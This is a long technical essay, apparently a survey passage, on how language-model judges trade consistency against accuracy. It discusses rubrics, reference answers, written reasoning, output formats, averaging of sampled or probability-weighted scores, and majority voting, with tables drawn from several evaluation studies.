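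Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The researchers then compared each model's average kappa with the annotators to the kappas between annotators, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. They called the 23 models within one standard deviation "human-like" and the four more than one standard deviation above "super-consistent". Those four were Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B.

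Han and colleagues leave open whether such judges are more reliable than people or just oversimplify. Both are possible, and a small calculation shows why kappa can't settle it. If every answer is either right or wrong, and each annotator labels 90% of them correctly with independent errors, then two annotators agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers. A judge that is always correct agrees with each annotator on 90%, so in this case high agreement does mean that the judge is better than a single person.

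Now suppose the answers are borderline, and 60% of qualified people would give no credit while 40% would give partial credit, both for good reasons. Two of these people would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the answers. A judge that always gives no credit would agree with each person on 60%, so it also beats human agreement, but only by ignoring a reasonable minority view. If the shop's support staff are split this way on whether a reply without the warranty deserves partial credit, a judge that always says no will look better than any of them.

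To tell the two cases apart, a team needs verified answers, or enough annotators per answer to see where people genuinely disagree. The difference between super-consistent and human-like judges in *Judge's Verdict* is also small. The best kappa was 0.813, compared with an average of 0.801 among the annotators. Bagel 34B is classed as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, even though GPT-4.5 scored 0.806 and is classed as human-like. This happens because the standard deviations come from only three pairs of annotators and the reference point shifts from model to model. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, none of the four super-consistent models would keep that label.

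### From comparing models to changing a prompt

All the correlations in this section come from comparing different models, but most teams want to know what will happen if they change the prompt of the model they already use. Consistency and accuracy can easily rise together across models but move in opposite directions when the prompt changes. Suppose a weak model has a flip rate of 10% and an accuracy of 65%, and a strong one has a flip rate of 4% and an accuracy of 90%. A new prompt lowers both flip rates by two points and both accuracies by three. With either prompt, the strong model is more consistent and more accurate than the weak one, so a researcher who compared the two would conclude that consistency and accuracy go together, even though the new prompt made both models more consistent and less accurate.

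SAGE runs into this problem when it is used to evaluate prompts. Having judges write one rubric per question and apply it to all the pairs reduced the share of order-dependent verdicts by 16.1% and the number of corrections needed by 11.0%. The paper describes this as a boost in performance. The rubrics did improve consistency, but the evidence that SAGE's scores reflect accuracy comes from comparing 13 models, not from comparing prompts. A rubric that favored the longer answer might improve both scores even more. Testing whether the judge's own rubrics made it more accurate would require comparing the same model's verdicts with labels before and after the change.

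Comparisons between models are still useful for choosing a model, and some of their findings also apply to prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are both very consistent and very accurate, so a team whose prompt achieves only one of the two hasn't necessarily hit a fundamental limit. The accuracy cap of $1 - f/2$ also holds for every prompt, because it follows from arithmetic. If 40% of verdicts under a new prompt depend on the order, accuracy over both orders can't exceed 80% on pairs with one correct answer.

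The essay audit includes a few tests that changed the prompt but kept the same judge, and they suggest that a prompt's effect varies a lot between models. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges' order from most lenient to most severe stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.89). When the English rubric was reworded, the correlation was only 0.56. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones raised some judges' average scores and lowered others', by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A team that copies a prompt because it worked well on another model therefore needs to measure severity again on its own model.

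## What rubrics, reference answers and written reasoning do to each goal

Few studies keep the model fixed, change one part of the judge prompt, and measure both consistency and accuracy before and after. Many measure only accuracy, and several use "consistency" to mean agreement across languages, prompts or sets of rules. The tests that meet all these conditions include one clear case where a change improved one goal and worsened the other, and the effect was small. More often, a change improves one and leaves the other about the same.

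### Leaving out the criteria or the reference answer

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of a judge prompt and measured consistency and accuracy each time. The full prompt contained criteria (what to assess, and what each score from 1 to 5 means) and a reference answer that would score 5. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scored responses from BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with nine kinds of task and hand-written criteria for each item. Each judge scored every response five times. The first number in each table cell is Krippendorff's alpha over the five scores, which measures consistency. The second is the correlation between their average and the human scores, which measures accuracy.

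| Prompt contains | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.908 / 0.666 | 0.912 / 0.664 | 0.806 / 0.641 |
| Reference only | 0.909 / 0.591 | 0.818 / 0.570 | 0.807 / 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 / 0.638 | 0.910 / 0.641 | 0.824 / 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.896 / 0.487 | 0.833 / 0.422 | 0.758 / 0.346 |

When the judges reasoned before scoring, removing the criteria lowered accuracy but not consistency. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores fell by 0.075, while its alpha changed by 0.001. Removing both the criteria and the reference answer lowered both accuracy and consistency, and Llama's correlation fell by almost half.

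Removing only the reference made GPT-4o more consistent but less accurate. Its alpha rose from 0.908 to 0.921, while its correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.638. The rise in alpha matters little in practice. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single score, the average of five scores has a reliability of 0.980 with the reference and 0.983 without it. By Spearman's formula, this raises the cap on the correlation by less than 0.002. The observed correlation fell by 0.028, so the loss must come almost entirely from repeatable error.

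Yamauchi and colleagues report no margins of error, and alpha could also have risen because the judge spread its scores more widely without a reference. Still, the increase is probably real for judges that reason first, because Llama's alpha also rose, by 0.018, and both judges' alphas rose on a second benchmark, EvalBiasBench. But when GPT-4o gave only a score, removing the reference slightly lowered alpha along with the correlation. Perhaps a reference gives a reasoning judge more differences to discuss, which it weighs differently from run to run. A gain of 0.013 in alpha would not justify dropping reference answers.

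The criteria can be short. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, slightly higher than describing all five, and alpha stayed high. The shop could therefore define a very good and a very bad reply, then test whether describing the scores in between helps.

### What a judge does with a reference answer

A reference can also make a judge less accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of AI agents that carry out requests by calling software tools. In the headphones example, such an agent might look up the order, check the warranty and open a repair case. The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: choosing the right tools, supplying the right arguments, calling the tools in the right order, and covering the whole request. A program scored the same criteria by comparing the agent's calls with a verified solution.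 The judges' accuracy is 100% minus their average distance from the program's scores.

Seeing the verified solution made the open models QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B more accurate, but lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to anchoring: these judges treated the reference as the only acceptable sequence of calls and marked down others that would have worked equally well. To test this, they gave Gemini a solution to an unrelated task. Its accuracy on medium and hard tasks was the same as with the right solution (86.4% and 78.9%), which they take as confirmation of anchoring.

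That result suggests that some other difference between the prompts with and without a reference may have changed Gemini's scores. If Gemini had compared each plan closely with an irrelevant solution, it would have failed nearly all of them, and its accuracy would have collapsed. The change may have come from the prompt without a reference, which told judges to give full marks when in doubt. That default works well when the agents are mostly right. In a separate test on hard tasks without a reference, Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks. Accuracy rose by at most 1 point on plans from the three strongest agents but by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest, which deserved full marks less often. Changing that one instruction thus had as large an effect as adding the reference.

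Pairs of judges also agreed more often without the reference, giving the same mark 92.6% of the time, compared with 79.1% with it. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the judges' default of full marks, since judges that all start there will often agree. On hard tasks attempted by the weakest agent, all six judges were less accurate without the reference, so a team that chose its prompt by agreement between judges would have chosen the worse one there.

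In mathematics, the most reliable approach seems to be explicitly asking the model to compare the student's solution with a reference answer. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, an ICLR 2026 paper on grading competition problems, tested a single-pass prompt that does this. The prompt ranked among the top three in correlation with human grades for all five models, and ranked first for three of them. Multi-step procedures, such as having models debate the grade, consistently did worse than simpler prompts.

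*RefGrader* takes a different view of multi-step grading. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flags wrong proofs in a single step but struggles to award the right partial credit. It adds steps that derive a rubric for each problem from reference solutions. These steps also compare the student's proof with a reference, so the two results are compatible.

No prompt was best on every problem. *Mixture of Graders*, a related paper, tested 13 grading strategies and found that the best strategy for a problem differed from the best overall strategy in 76% of cases. This is weaker evidence for choosing a strategy per problem than it seems, because the best strategy for each problem was identified in hindsight. Even if all 13 were equally good and luck alone decided which was best on each problem, any fixed choice would not be the best one 92% of the time, so some of the 76% is probably noise.

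### Longer prompts and stricter judges

Judges can have nearly the same accuracy with two different prompts but make quite different errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had judges decide whether 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very difficult exam questions were correct. The judges also saw the verified answers. The study tested 60 designs, combining ten models, three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort, and their accuracies ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

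The paper defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Multiplying this share by the number of errors gives the number of wrong answers accepted under each prompt, out of 12,000 verdicts. The remaining errors are correct answers that the judge rejected.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
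| Bare instruction | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| More instructions and four examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Detailed principles, steps and 14 examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Leniency fell by 29 points, mainly because the judges rejected three times as many right answers. They also accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, but this better detection explains only a minor part of the fall.

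The wording of the longest prompt may explain much of this. It required judges to check the reasoning even when the final answer matched the verified one, and to fail the whole response for a single critical error. The bare prompt had no such rule. The long prompt is a different instrument in Kishore's terms, and some of the verdicts counted as errors may result from judges following their instructions.

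The small average loss of accuracy came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 errors with the bare prompt and 76 with the longest, and GPT-5.6 Terra made 31 and 78. The other eight models together made 31 fewer errors with the longest prompt, and six of them became more accurate.

These accuracies are partly circular, because the judges helped to create the labels. When at least 90% of the 60 designs gave the same verdict, that verdict became the label. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and people decided the other 47. All the designs agreed on 429 answers, so none of them could be marked wrong on those. If a design correctly rejected an answer that nearly all the others accepted, it would have been marked wrong.

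Which prompt looks more accurate depends on the source of the labels. On the 124 answers where the designs nearly agreed, the labels came from a majority of judges, and errors rose from 47 with the bare prompt to 159 with the longest. On the 47 answers that people labelled, errors fell from 359 to 316, which is not a statistically significant change. Two thirds of the judges used a shorter prompt, so their majority labels may favour shorter prompts, and it is unclear whether the longest prompt is really less accurate.

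Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report a switch rate, the share of answers whose verdict changes when only one design choice changes. Changing the prompt switched 2.5% of verdicts on average, changing the reasoning effort 2.0%, and changing the model 4.1%. On the 47 ambiguous answers, the figures were 17.5%, 13.5% and 36.5%.

When only the prompt changes, a switch rate measures wording consistency. Unlike a flip rate, it doesn't come from rerunning an identical design, so it also includes run noise, in an amount that is hard to estimate. Changing the reasoning effort switched 2.0% of verdicts without significantly favoring either direction, which is the pattern run noise alone would produce. Much of the 2.5% for prompts could also be noise. But the prompt switches mostly went in one direction. Between the bare prompt and the longest, 2.5% of verdicts went from "correct" to "incorrect" and only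 0.6% went the other way.

In a second experiment, which used human labels throughout, longer prompts improved accuracy on rating toxicity, the more subjective of two tasks. The same ten models rated 521 sentences, each of which 15 people had also rated. Agreement with the human average (alpha) rose from 0.910 with the bare prompt to 0.941 with the longest, and the mean absolute error fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. On the other task, ratings of positive or negative sentiment barely changed.

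Part of the gain on toxicity came from clearing up a confusing scale. One version ran from −3 to 3, and judges seem to have read 0 as "neutral" when it was supposed to mean moderately toxic. The longest prompt described every point on the scale, which largely removed the confusion. With the −3 to 3 scale excluded, the average offset still fell, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff generally recommend minimal prompts, but their toxicity results suggest an exception for tasks where people could reasonably read the scale in more than one way.

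### When written reasoning helps

In the experiments by Yamauchi and colleagues, written reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-4o when the prompt contained both the criteria and a reference. Without the criteria, reasoning improved consistency much more than accuracy. Removing the criteria from the score-only prompt had lowered alpha and correlation by 0.094 each, and reasoning restored 0.091 of the alpha but only 0.021 of the correlation. Apparently reasoning led the judge to apply a similar standard on each run, but often not the one people used. A team that checked only whether its judge's scores were consistent would have concluded that reasoning makes written criteria unnecessary.

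The pattern was different on EvalBiasBench, which tests whether judges are misled by answers that look good but don't follow the instructions. Reasoning raised alpha from 0.647 to 0.869 when the reference was missing, but lowered it slightly, from 0.856 to 0.839, when only the criteria were missing. GPT-4o wrote the criteria for this benchmark, so they may have been less useful than the hand-written ones. Reasoning may make a judge more consistent when the prompt lacks the information that would otherwise determine the verdict, which differs from task to task. Yamauchi and colleagues give no correlations with human scores on this benchmark, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

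The results on mathematics seem to contradict these findings. *Rethinking LLM Judges* found that free reasoning often made judges less consistent and had no significant effect on their accuracy, measured as agreement with human grades. When the prompt prescribed how to reason, agreement was often better than with no reasoning, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

The difference in tasks may account for the conflict. In BIGGEN-Bench, the judge was told to base its feedback strictly on a rubric, which already structures the reasoning. Without that structure, a judge reviewing a long proof can start from a different step on each run and find a different flaw. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that reasoning helps when a judge has to verify something explicitly, as in mathematics and coding, and adds little when the right choice is obvious. Reasoning can also do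 harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. These findings come from individual cases, but they suggest that a prompt should tell the judge what to check and what to ignore.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and consistency on a task where verification matters. Its judges checked 653 requirements from 141 instructions, such as writing exactly two sentences or avoiding the letter "e", and labelled each one met, partly met or not met. The judges were more accurate with reasoning, but not uniformly more consistent. When judges were compared with each other, the more accurate ones weren't always more consistent.

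Lee and colleagues measured accuracy at temperature 0 and consistency over five runs at temperature 1, so the two results describe the same judge under different settings. They counted a requirement as inconsistent if even one of the five labels differed. If a judge departs from its usual label 5% of the time, about 23% of requirements will count as inconsistent, so these rates look much worse than flip rates. Because people had labelled 85% of the requirements as met, the study also reports an accuracy score that gives the three labels equal weight.

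In two other studies, reasoning hardly affected accuracy. Verma and colleagues switched QwQ-32B's reasoning on and off in 24 comparisons and found a difference of at most 0.3 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges were 96.4% accurate with low reasoning effort and 96.5% accurate with the default effort. Both tasks gave the judges substantial help, either a verified answer or a separate question about each kind of mistake, so these results fit the finding that reasoning adds little to a complete prompt. Neither comparison included repeated runs, so reasoning might still have affected consistency.

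### Explanations and agreement across languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They changed two parts of GPT-4o's prompt, the level of detail in the rubric and whether the judge had to explain its score in a sentence or two. All the answers were correct reference answers, so every score should have been a 5. These are the results for questions about short passages in 11 languages:

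| Rubric | Output | Agreement across languages (kappa) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Score only | 0.252 | 4.66 |
| General | Score and explanation | 0.321 | 4.57 |
| Specific | Score only | 0.215 | 4.63 |
| Specific | Score and explanation | 0.224 | 4.67 |

Explanations raised agreement under both rubrics, and again on a set of translations, though the gains under the specific rubric were below 0.01. Under the general rubric, explanations also moved the average score further from 5, so accuracy fell as agreement rose. With explanations in both cases, replacing the general rubric with the specific one lowered agreement from 0.321 to 0.224 but moved the average score closer to 5, from 4.57 to 4.67.

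This apparent trade-off may come partly from kappa's dependence on the mix of scores. Fu and Liu's yes-or-no results show that kappa can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 marked 97.7% of the answers correct, with a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o marked 92.0% of the same answers correct, with a kappa of 0.37. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time and GPT-4o about 91%. GPT-4o therefore has the higher kappa even though its verdicts differ between languages more than twice as often.

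The explanations could have raised kappa in the same way, by making the scores more varied. Raw agreement would help show whether they did. The test also contains no wrong answers, so the average score measures only severity, and the results don't show whether explanations helped GPT-4o tell good answers from bad.

### Structured prompts and output formats

Many teams want the judge's verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Verma and colleagues compared a structured prompt of this kind, which had a rubric and a score for each of the four things they measured, with a free-form version. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B's plans and could see the verified solution, it was 4.8 to 6.5 points more accurate with the structured prompt, the largest effect of any setting they tested.

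The results were weaker with a second pair of models, in which QwQ-32B judged a much smaller agent. The structured prompt gained 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones but lost 0.8 on hard ones. The structured prompt also has both a rubric for each score and a fixed format, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Accuracy depended heavily on the criteria in the work by Yamauchi and colleagues, so the rubrics may well account for most of the improvement.

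A fixed format solves the parsing problem but doesn't necessarily make verdicts consistent between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a parser could not read about 24% of one judge's free-form verdicts, and enforcing a format reduced this to almost zero. The judges still wrote their explanation before the verdict, and their verdicts varied between runs with or without the fixed format.

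Prompt improvements often carry over poorly to other models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested nine strategies for reducing bias on five judges. One strategy raised agreement with the labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. With the best strategy, the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement, the highest of any judge-strategy combination.

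### Rules in a long list

Adding rules to a rubric can change how a judge applies the rules already in it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether a chatbot's reply broke one rule, and then whether it broke any rule in a larger set that included the first. The rules came from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a parent asked about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old, and the chatbot called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke the rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules together.

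In nearly all the contradictions, the judge was more lenient on the full set, and contradictions became more common as the set grew. This happened with every model tested. Asking for structured reasoning did not reliably help, in contrast to the results on mathematics. Clearer rules and further training of the judge did help.

Checking rules one at a time gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so leniency towards long lists is probably not the whole explanation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies on each rule, and its errors are independent, 57 separate checks will flag 44% of harmless replies at least once. A single check of the whole set with the same error rate would wrongly flag only 1%. Most of the contradictions would then look like leniency on the full set, and they would increase with the number of rules. The melatonin case seems to be a real miss, but finding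 out how many of the others are requires labels.

A shop with 30 rules for its support chatbot could check each reply against all of them in one call, which risks missing violations, or make a separate call for each rule, which produces more false alarms. To choose, the shop needs to measure the sensitivity and specificity of both methods on the same labelled replies. Results from testing each rule separately don't show how well the judge applies the full list.

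Clearer wording is the change with the fewest drawbacks in these studies. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, reports that small phrasing problems in the rubrics often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with human grades. The team found many of these problems only after reviewing every solution by hand.

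## Fixed output, averaged scores and repeated votes

A team can also keep the same judge prompt but change how it turns the model's output into a score. In theory, averaging several sampled scores, or calculating the average directly from the score distribution, should give fairly repeatable results while keeping the information in less probable scores. This mostly works in experiments, but it doesn't correct errors that recur on every run, such as the harsh grading by Sunkavalli's essay judges.

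### One greedy score against five samples

Yamauchi and colleagues had their judges score each response once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then reduced the five scores to the most common one, the median or the mean. These are the correlations with human scores when the prompt contained both criteria and a reference answer:

| Stored score | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning first |
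|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy score | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five | 0.647 | 0.643 | 0.625 |
| Median of five | 0.648 | 0.651 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |

The mean had the highest correlation in all 12 combinations of judge and prompt. On average, its correlation was 0.037 higher than that of greedy decoding, while the most common score's was 0.016 higher. This fits the theory, because voting discards the less common scores.

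Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that sampling captures human preferences better than greedy decoding. But they compared one greedy call with five sampled ones, which doesn't show that a single sampled score beats a greedy one. Their own figures suggest that it doesn't. With reliabilities of 0.908 for GPT-4o's single scores and 0.980 for its five-run averages, Spearman's formula implies that a single sampled score should correlate with the human scores at about

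$$0.666 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.908}{0.980}} = 0.641,$$

compared with 0.635 for greedy decoding. For Llama the estimate is 0.589, compared with 0.593. Nearly all of the gain with this prompt therefore seems to come from averaging.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested this more directly. They had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each of 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and counted a result as correct only if the right answer scored highest.

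| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| Average of eight scores | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Temperature made no significant difference with single scores, but averages were 4.4 points better at the more random setting. Averaging helped even at temperature 0, because the hosted model's output still varied. A team that stores single scores therefore loses little by choosing the lowest temperature, but one that averages should probably leave some randomness in.

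### Averaging the score distribution

If the provider reveals token probabilities, a team can calculate the average score from a single call. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this method with taking the most probable score. Suppose the shop's judge has written "Score:" and is about to write the number.

1. The shop reads the probability of each possible next token. Here "5" has 27%, "4" has 54% and "3" has 9%, with the other 10% on tokens that aren't scores.
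2. It drops the tokens that aren't scores and divides the rest by their total of 90%, which gives 30%, 60% and 10%.
3. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results: 5 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.2.

As a formula, with $p_k$ for the probability of the token for score $k$,

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

With a score-only prompt, this is the average the shop would get from infinitely many samples at temperature 1, without the random variation between runs. Small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still change the probabilities, but they move the score by only a small fraction of a point, whereas with greedy decoding they can turn a 4 into a 5.

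Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of replies from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judges scored replies one at a time, scored two together, or named the better one, each with and without reasoning. The mean was more accurate than the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. Many comparisons share the same replies and judges, so they aren't independent, but some of the gains were large. When the judges scored replies one at a time without reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

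Nearly all of this gain comes from ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the means picked the better reply 72% of the time. Since a tie earned half credit, breaking the ties this way should add about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. Llama's most probable scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the means were right on 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points it gained. So a judge's less probable scores carry information about quality, at least on these benchmarks.

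A finer scale is a poor substitute for averaging. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. The best scale also seems to vary with the dataset and model. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of dataset and small open model, and each scale did best on at least one. Averages beat the most probable score in most of their usable runs, so averaging is a safer default than any particular scale.

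### Reasoning narrows the distribution

When a judge model reasons first, the reasoning often determines the score before the model outputs it. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when GPT-4o scored single replies on RewardBench, reasoning cut the standard deviation of its score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's width, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 9. Averaging over the distribution then adds little information beyond the most probable score.

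Removing the reasoning made the averaged scores 6.5 points more accurate across the four judges, compared with 1.4 points for the most probable scores. Most of the 6.5-point gain came from the small models, which improved by between 6.6 and 10.6 points, while GPT-4o improved by only 0.6. Reasoning was more useful when the judges had to choose the better of two replies. Without it, the accuracy of the small judge Prometheus 2 on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance.

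A narrower distribution does not mean that the judge is more consistent from run to run. Wang, Zhang and Choi used greedy decoding for the reasoning, so they measured the spread of scores that could follow one fixed text. If $c$ is the reasoning and $s$ the score, the full variance over repeated runs is

$$\text{Var}(s) = E[\text{Var}(s \mid c)] + \text{Var}(E[s \mid c]).$$

The first term is the average spread of scores after a given piece of reasoning, and the second is the variation in scores between pieces of reasoning. Suppose the reasoning focuses on the missing warranty in half the runs and always leads to a 3, while in the other half it focuses on the correct policy and always leads to a 5. The first term is zero, but the scores have a standard deviation of one point. Detecting the second term requires repeated runs.

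The same limitation applies to the accuracy results. A judge that reasons once produces only one line of argument, and averaging over several might recover the accuracy lost to the narrow distribution. In the tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, GPT-4o's five-run averages did equally well with and without reasoning. But reasoning hardly hurt GPT-4o in the other study either, so this result doesn't show whether averaging would help small models.

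### When the next token is not a verdict

If the judge was about to write an explanation instead of a verdict, most of the probability will be on ordinary words. The second step of the calculation can hide this, because dividing by the small remainder still produces what looks like a verdict.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often small open models start with something other than a verdict when comparing two responses. The prompt asked for exactly one character, but on JudgeBench three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. The researchers collected 924 such pairs and read a verdict from the first token anyway. That verdict changed with the order of the responses on 89.7% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. In nearly every case where the first-token verdict changed,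 it had picked the response shown first both times.

The problem was hard to detect from accuracy, which changed by less than a point in seven of ten tests. A judge that always picks the first response is right half the time when each pair is shown in both orders, and the judges were already near chance on these pairs. Repeating the runs would not have helped either, because the token probabilities barely change between runs.

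A team can check how often the judge's most probable first token is a valid verdict. This requires no labelled data, but the team has to repeat the check for every prompt, because small changes to a prompt can affect the rate. Changing the verdict labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 51% to 68%. Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token when it is a verdict and otherwise letting the judge write out its answer, which avoided 85.5% of the writing in their tests. However, on up to 5.5% of pairs, a judge began with one letter but reached the other after writing out its reasoning.

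### Contradictions between scores and comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) uses score distributions to reduce two other kinds of inconsistency, neither of which involves judging the same input twice. In the first, a judge gives reply A a higher score than reply B but prefers B when it compares them directly. In the second, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or it ties A with B and B with C but not A with C.

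For scores, TrustJudge asks for a number out of 100, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result to the original five-point scale. For comparisons, the judge sees the pair in both orders, and the method adds the probabilities of each outcome across the two. Suppose that in one order the judge gives A a 55% chance of being better and B a 40% chance, and in the other order it gives A 20% and B 70%. The usual method records a tie because the two verdicts differ. TrustJudge picks B, whose total is 1.10 to A's 0.75.

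With Llama 3.1 70B, contradictions between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. The share of five-reply groups with at least one contradictory set of comparisons fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

Part of this improvement comes from how contradictions are defined. Two replies with the same score count as a contradiction unless the judge also calls them a tie when comparing them directly. Fractional scores rarely tie, so adding a tiny random number to each whole score would remove about half of these contradictions without making the judge any better. Ties also caused most of the contradictory comparisons, and TrustJudge produces fewer ties.

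Whether accuracy held up matters more. The last two columns show how often TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference than the ordinary score was, so 50% means no difference.

| Judge | Correct comparisons, usual method | Correct comparisons, TrustJudge | Closer scores, 5-point scale | Closer scores, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.1% | 78.9% | 45.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 81.7% | 56.8% | 51.9% |
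| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.4% | 81.6% | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 81.5% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The scores were about as accurate as before, and slightly less accurate for the smallest judge on the five-point scale. The comparisons became more accurate for every judge, but the baseline was weak because it turned every disagreement between the two orders into a tie, and a tie always counted as wrong. Picking a winner at random would have got half of those pairs right, so for Llama 3.1 70B it would match TrustJudge's gain of 1.2 points if only 2.4% of pairs were such ties.

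Wang, Zhang and Choi provide better evidence for combining the two orders this way. When Llama 3.1 8B could answer "first", "second" or "tie", adding up the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties given half credit. When a judge's verdict depends on the order, its preference is often stronger in the order where it picks the better reply.

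TrustJudge doesn't remove variation between runs, because its judges run at a temperature of 1 and explain their verdicts before giving them, so each average still depends on one sampled explanation. As printed, its formula for scores also exponentiates the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which would give all scores similar weights and pull every average toward the middle of the scale. A team that adopts the method can avoid this by weighting each score by its probability.

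### How many votes a stable verdict needs

The usual way to combine pairwise verdicts from repeated runs is a majority vote. Yagubyan used the 50 runs on each pair to estimate how often fewer votes would produce the same winner as all 50. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, which is 100% minus the mean flip rate. The table shows how many votes it took to match the majority more often.

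| Questions | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

The figure of 11 is an average over two very different groups, so it suits few individual questions. If a judge picks the same reply in 90% of runs, three votes are enough to find its majority with 95% probability. At 75% it takes nine, at 60% about 65, and at 54% about 420. It is hard to see why anyone would pay for 420 votes to learn that a judge leans very slightly toward one reply. Calling the pair a tie is cheaper and arguably more honest. (Some deployed pipelines go further and accept a verdict only if a whole panel agrees, as the next section describes.)

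This curve measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict, not how often the verdict is right. The runs behind it used temperature 1, whereas Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature 0. The judges changed their verdicts much less often at temperature 0, so most of the ten runs would repeat the first verdict.

### Eight calls to a small model

Lail and Markham compared averaged scores with known answers to find out whether repeated runs make a judge more accurate. They also tried adding one sentence of criteria for each type of question, such as an instruction to check that mathematical reasoning is valid. Costs are relative to one GPT-5.4 score per answer without criteria.

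| Judge | Scores per answer | Accuracy | Cost | Accuracy with criteria | Cost with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 1.2 | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 84.8% | 1.3 | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | 0.4 | – | – |

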